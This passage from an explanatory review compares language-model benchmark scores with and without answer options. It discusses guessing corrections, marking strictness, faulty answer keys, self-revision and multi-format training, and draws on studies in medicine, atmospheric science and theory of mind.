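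A poor matcher can by itself create a gap in scores between formats. In Hanna and Feng's two-stage tests, hiding the options lowered accuracy far more when a program matched the text than when a language model did.

### How large is the gap?

Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks with and without options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning, and the difference was larger still for models trained to reason. To allow for guessing, the researchers calculated

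excess accuracy = accuracy with options − [free accuracy + (1 − free accuracy) / K]

The part in brackets is the expected score of a model that uses its free answer when that answer is right and otherwise guesses. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% right without options, so its expected score on four-option questions is about 83%. Its excess therefore can't be more than about 17 points.

Picking the option nearest to a calculated answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options but wrong without them. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to scores without options when models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose at once. Part of the gap between the two scores may come from strict marking, because the program that marked the free answers would reject 2.887 if the listed answer was 2.89.

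Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, posed 670 atmospheric-science problems, once with four options and once with the options hidden. Without options, the model had to write a program that computed the answer. They accepted any number within 20% of the key. The table gives results in percent for the three models they ran in both formats. The gap compares the last two scores.

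| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 |

Faulty answer keys account for some of this gap. The problems came from 67 templates, and an audit flagged 19 of them. Removing those 19 raised computed accuracy by 6 to 18 points but accuracy with options by only 2 to 6. The gap was then 12 to 27 points across these three models and three others whose multiple-choice scores had already appeared elsewhere. The program also has to get every part of a multi-part problem right, while one letter can earn full credit. On a separate set of 436 carefully checked problems, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% without options. Those are different questions, but the result shows that strong models can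 do very well without options when the questions are clear.

The gap between scores with and without options varies widely by subject. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test on medical imaging, removing the options lowered the frontier models' scores by 35.5 to 36.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B's score by 56.1 points. Without options, the frontier models still scored 92.5% to 95.5% on questions about how tissue properties affect image contrast. On questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners, accuracy fell from 88.2–94.6% with options to 13.8–29.8% without. Such product-specific details may be much easier to recognise than to recall.

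The gap between scores with and without answer options also varies by language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports average gaps across regions of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5's gap on Arabic news was 32 points.

### Small gaps and reversed gaps

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences on 162 medical cases from MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek R1 scored 86.4% with options and 80.9% without, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with options and 88.9% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some disagreement doesn't show in these totals but can be worked out from the error counts.

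| Cases answered correctly | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| In both formats | 126 | 136 |
| Only with options | 14 | 11 |
| Only without options | 5 | 8 |
| In neither | 17 | 7 |

For each model, the formats gave different results on 19 cases, or 12%. Clinicians judged 17 of Gemini's 18 wrong free-response answers to be reasonable, though they didn't match the answer key. Counting those 17 as correct would raise its free-response score to 99.4%, above its multiple-choice score. But that comparison would unfairly favor the free-response format, because the researchers did not review Gemini's wrong multiple-choice answers in the same way.

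An older study, *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, found larger losses. Removing the options lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 90% to 73.1% on one-step questions and from 83.6% to 57.4% on multi-step questions. Without options, it got 84.2% of diagnosis questions right but only 51.2% of questions about managing a patient. Another 32.6% of its management answers were indeterminate, perhaps because several next steps can be acceptable.

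Options can also lower scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better without options on HiToM, a test of tracking what characters in a story believe. With options, they often stopped working through the story in order and tried to justify the listed answers. Non-reasoning models were less accurate without options. HiToM answers are short and come straight from the story, so imprecise marking is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' improvement.

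*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, contains a similar case. On one topic, GPT-4o did better when it answered without options than when it solved the problem first and then matched its answer to the options. Of its wrong choices, 78% differed from the correct value by at least 10%, so most were not near misses.

### Revising answers in each format

Format may also affect whether a model can correct itself. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models to review and revise their answers five times. They used two datasets available in both formats: DisambiguationQA, about what pronouns refer to, and TinyTruthfulQA, about common misconceptions. The table shows the six models' average percentage accuracy with the simplest of three prompting strategies.

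| Format | DisambiguationQA, first answer | After five revisions | TinyTruthfulQA, first answer | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 21.3 | 21.7 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| Multiple choice | 36.5 | 38.2 | 57.5 | 61.9 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that when models revise their answers repeatedly, free-text answers improve quickly and then drift, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly and steadily. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. In the first revision, average free-text accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points on DisambiguationQA and fell on TinyTruthfulQA with every prompting strategy. The evidence that free-text answers change more often is stronger. They switched more often both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, while a wrong first choice in the multiple-choice format seldom became right. For example, when asked which church all Mexicans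 belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first named the Roman Catholic Church in both formats. It withdrew that answer at the first revision in free text, but with options it didn't choose the correct answer, that there is no such church, until the fifth.

The levels of accuracy are harder to compare, partly because language models marked the free answers and a text rule marked the choices. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored 51.6% on TinyTruthfulQA with free answers and 13.7% with options, so it may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. In the paper's printed DisambiguationQA example, the reference for the free answer names the client but the correct option names the engineer, so unless that is a misprint, the two versions had contradictory answer keys.

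### Training across formats

Format also affects how models reason. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) found that a question's format changed models' reasoning strategies more than its subject did. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* tested whether training could make answers more consistent across formats. It used 11,842 questions, each rewritten as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. A question counted as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions that GLM4-9B, an open model, solved after different kinds of training.

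| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Every question in all formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

The second and third rows used the same number of training examples, so the amount of training can't explain the difference between them. Extra multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score by more than five points but left the score on open questions unchanged, so a developer who tracked only the first column would overestimate the model's progress. For the third row, the researchers chose the questions on which the model's accuracy had varied most between formats.

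Human reviewers judged that 91.67% of the rewrites they checked kept the original answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, training on every format raised accuracy on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%. GLM4-32B, a larger model without any of this training, solved 26.0% of the original test questions in all four formats, more than the fully trained 9B model.

### The case for keeping a fixed list

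Multiple choice still has the advantage of exact marking, because once a program has found the letter, no second model has to interpret it. In the multi-format study, a majority vote of three strong judge models agreed with human markers on 95.33% of 200 replies. That is good agreement, but errors on about 5% of answers could matter when two models' scores are only two points apart.

Many real tasks also require a choice from a fixed list. A hospital may need one of a few urgency levels for each patient, or one permitted value for each field of a record. Rahmani and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, which often must choose from a fixed set of actions. A free answer would still have to be converted into one of the permitted options, which adds another chance for error.

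This argument applies best when the test uses the same list of options as the real task. An exam question has distractors written around one correct answer, while an urgency scale is the same for every patient, so a high exam score is only indirect evidence that the model will use the scale well.

### What the two scores reveal about knowledge

A lower score without options doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared the formats before and after pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller. After pruning, models lost 5% of the accuracy they could lose when they chose an option, 10% when they wrote an answer with the options shown, and 21% when they wrote one without them. With more similar distractors, multiple-choice accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.0% to 82.1%. The pruned models could still recognise many answers that they no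 longer produced without options.

To interpret a gap between the two scores, an evaluator has to compare the answers question by question, as in the four-outcome comparison for extraction. If the model is right in both formats, that is good evidence that its success doesn't depend on the list of options. If it is right only with options, a person should first check whether the free answer was acceptable and whether the question was clear without the list. If it is right only without options, the grader may have marked the free answer too leniently.

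Similar total scores don't show that the two formats agree, as the medical cases illustrate. A large gap between them doesn't measure how much a model is guessing, because recognising the right option, marking and faulty answer keys also contribute to it. If a model picks Orrin Shipping from the list but writes "Halden Bank" without it, the evaluator can conclude that the model can select the right employer from those options, but not that it can extract the name without them.
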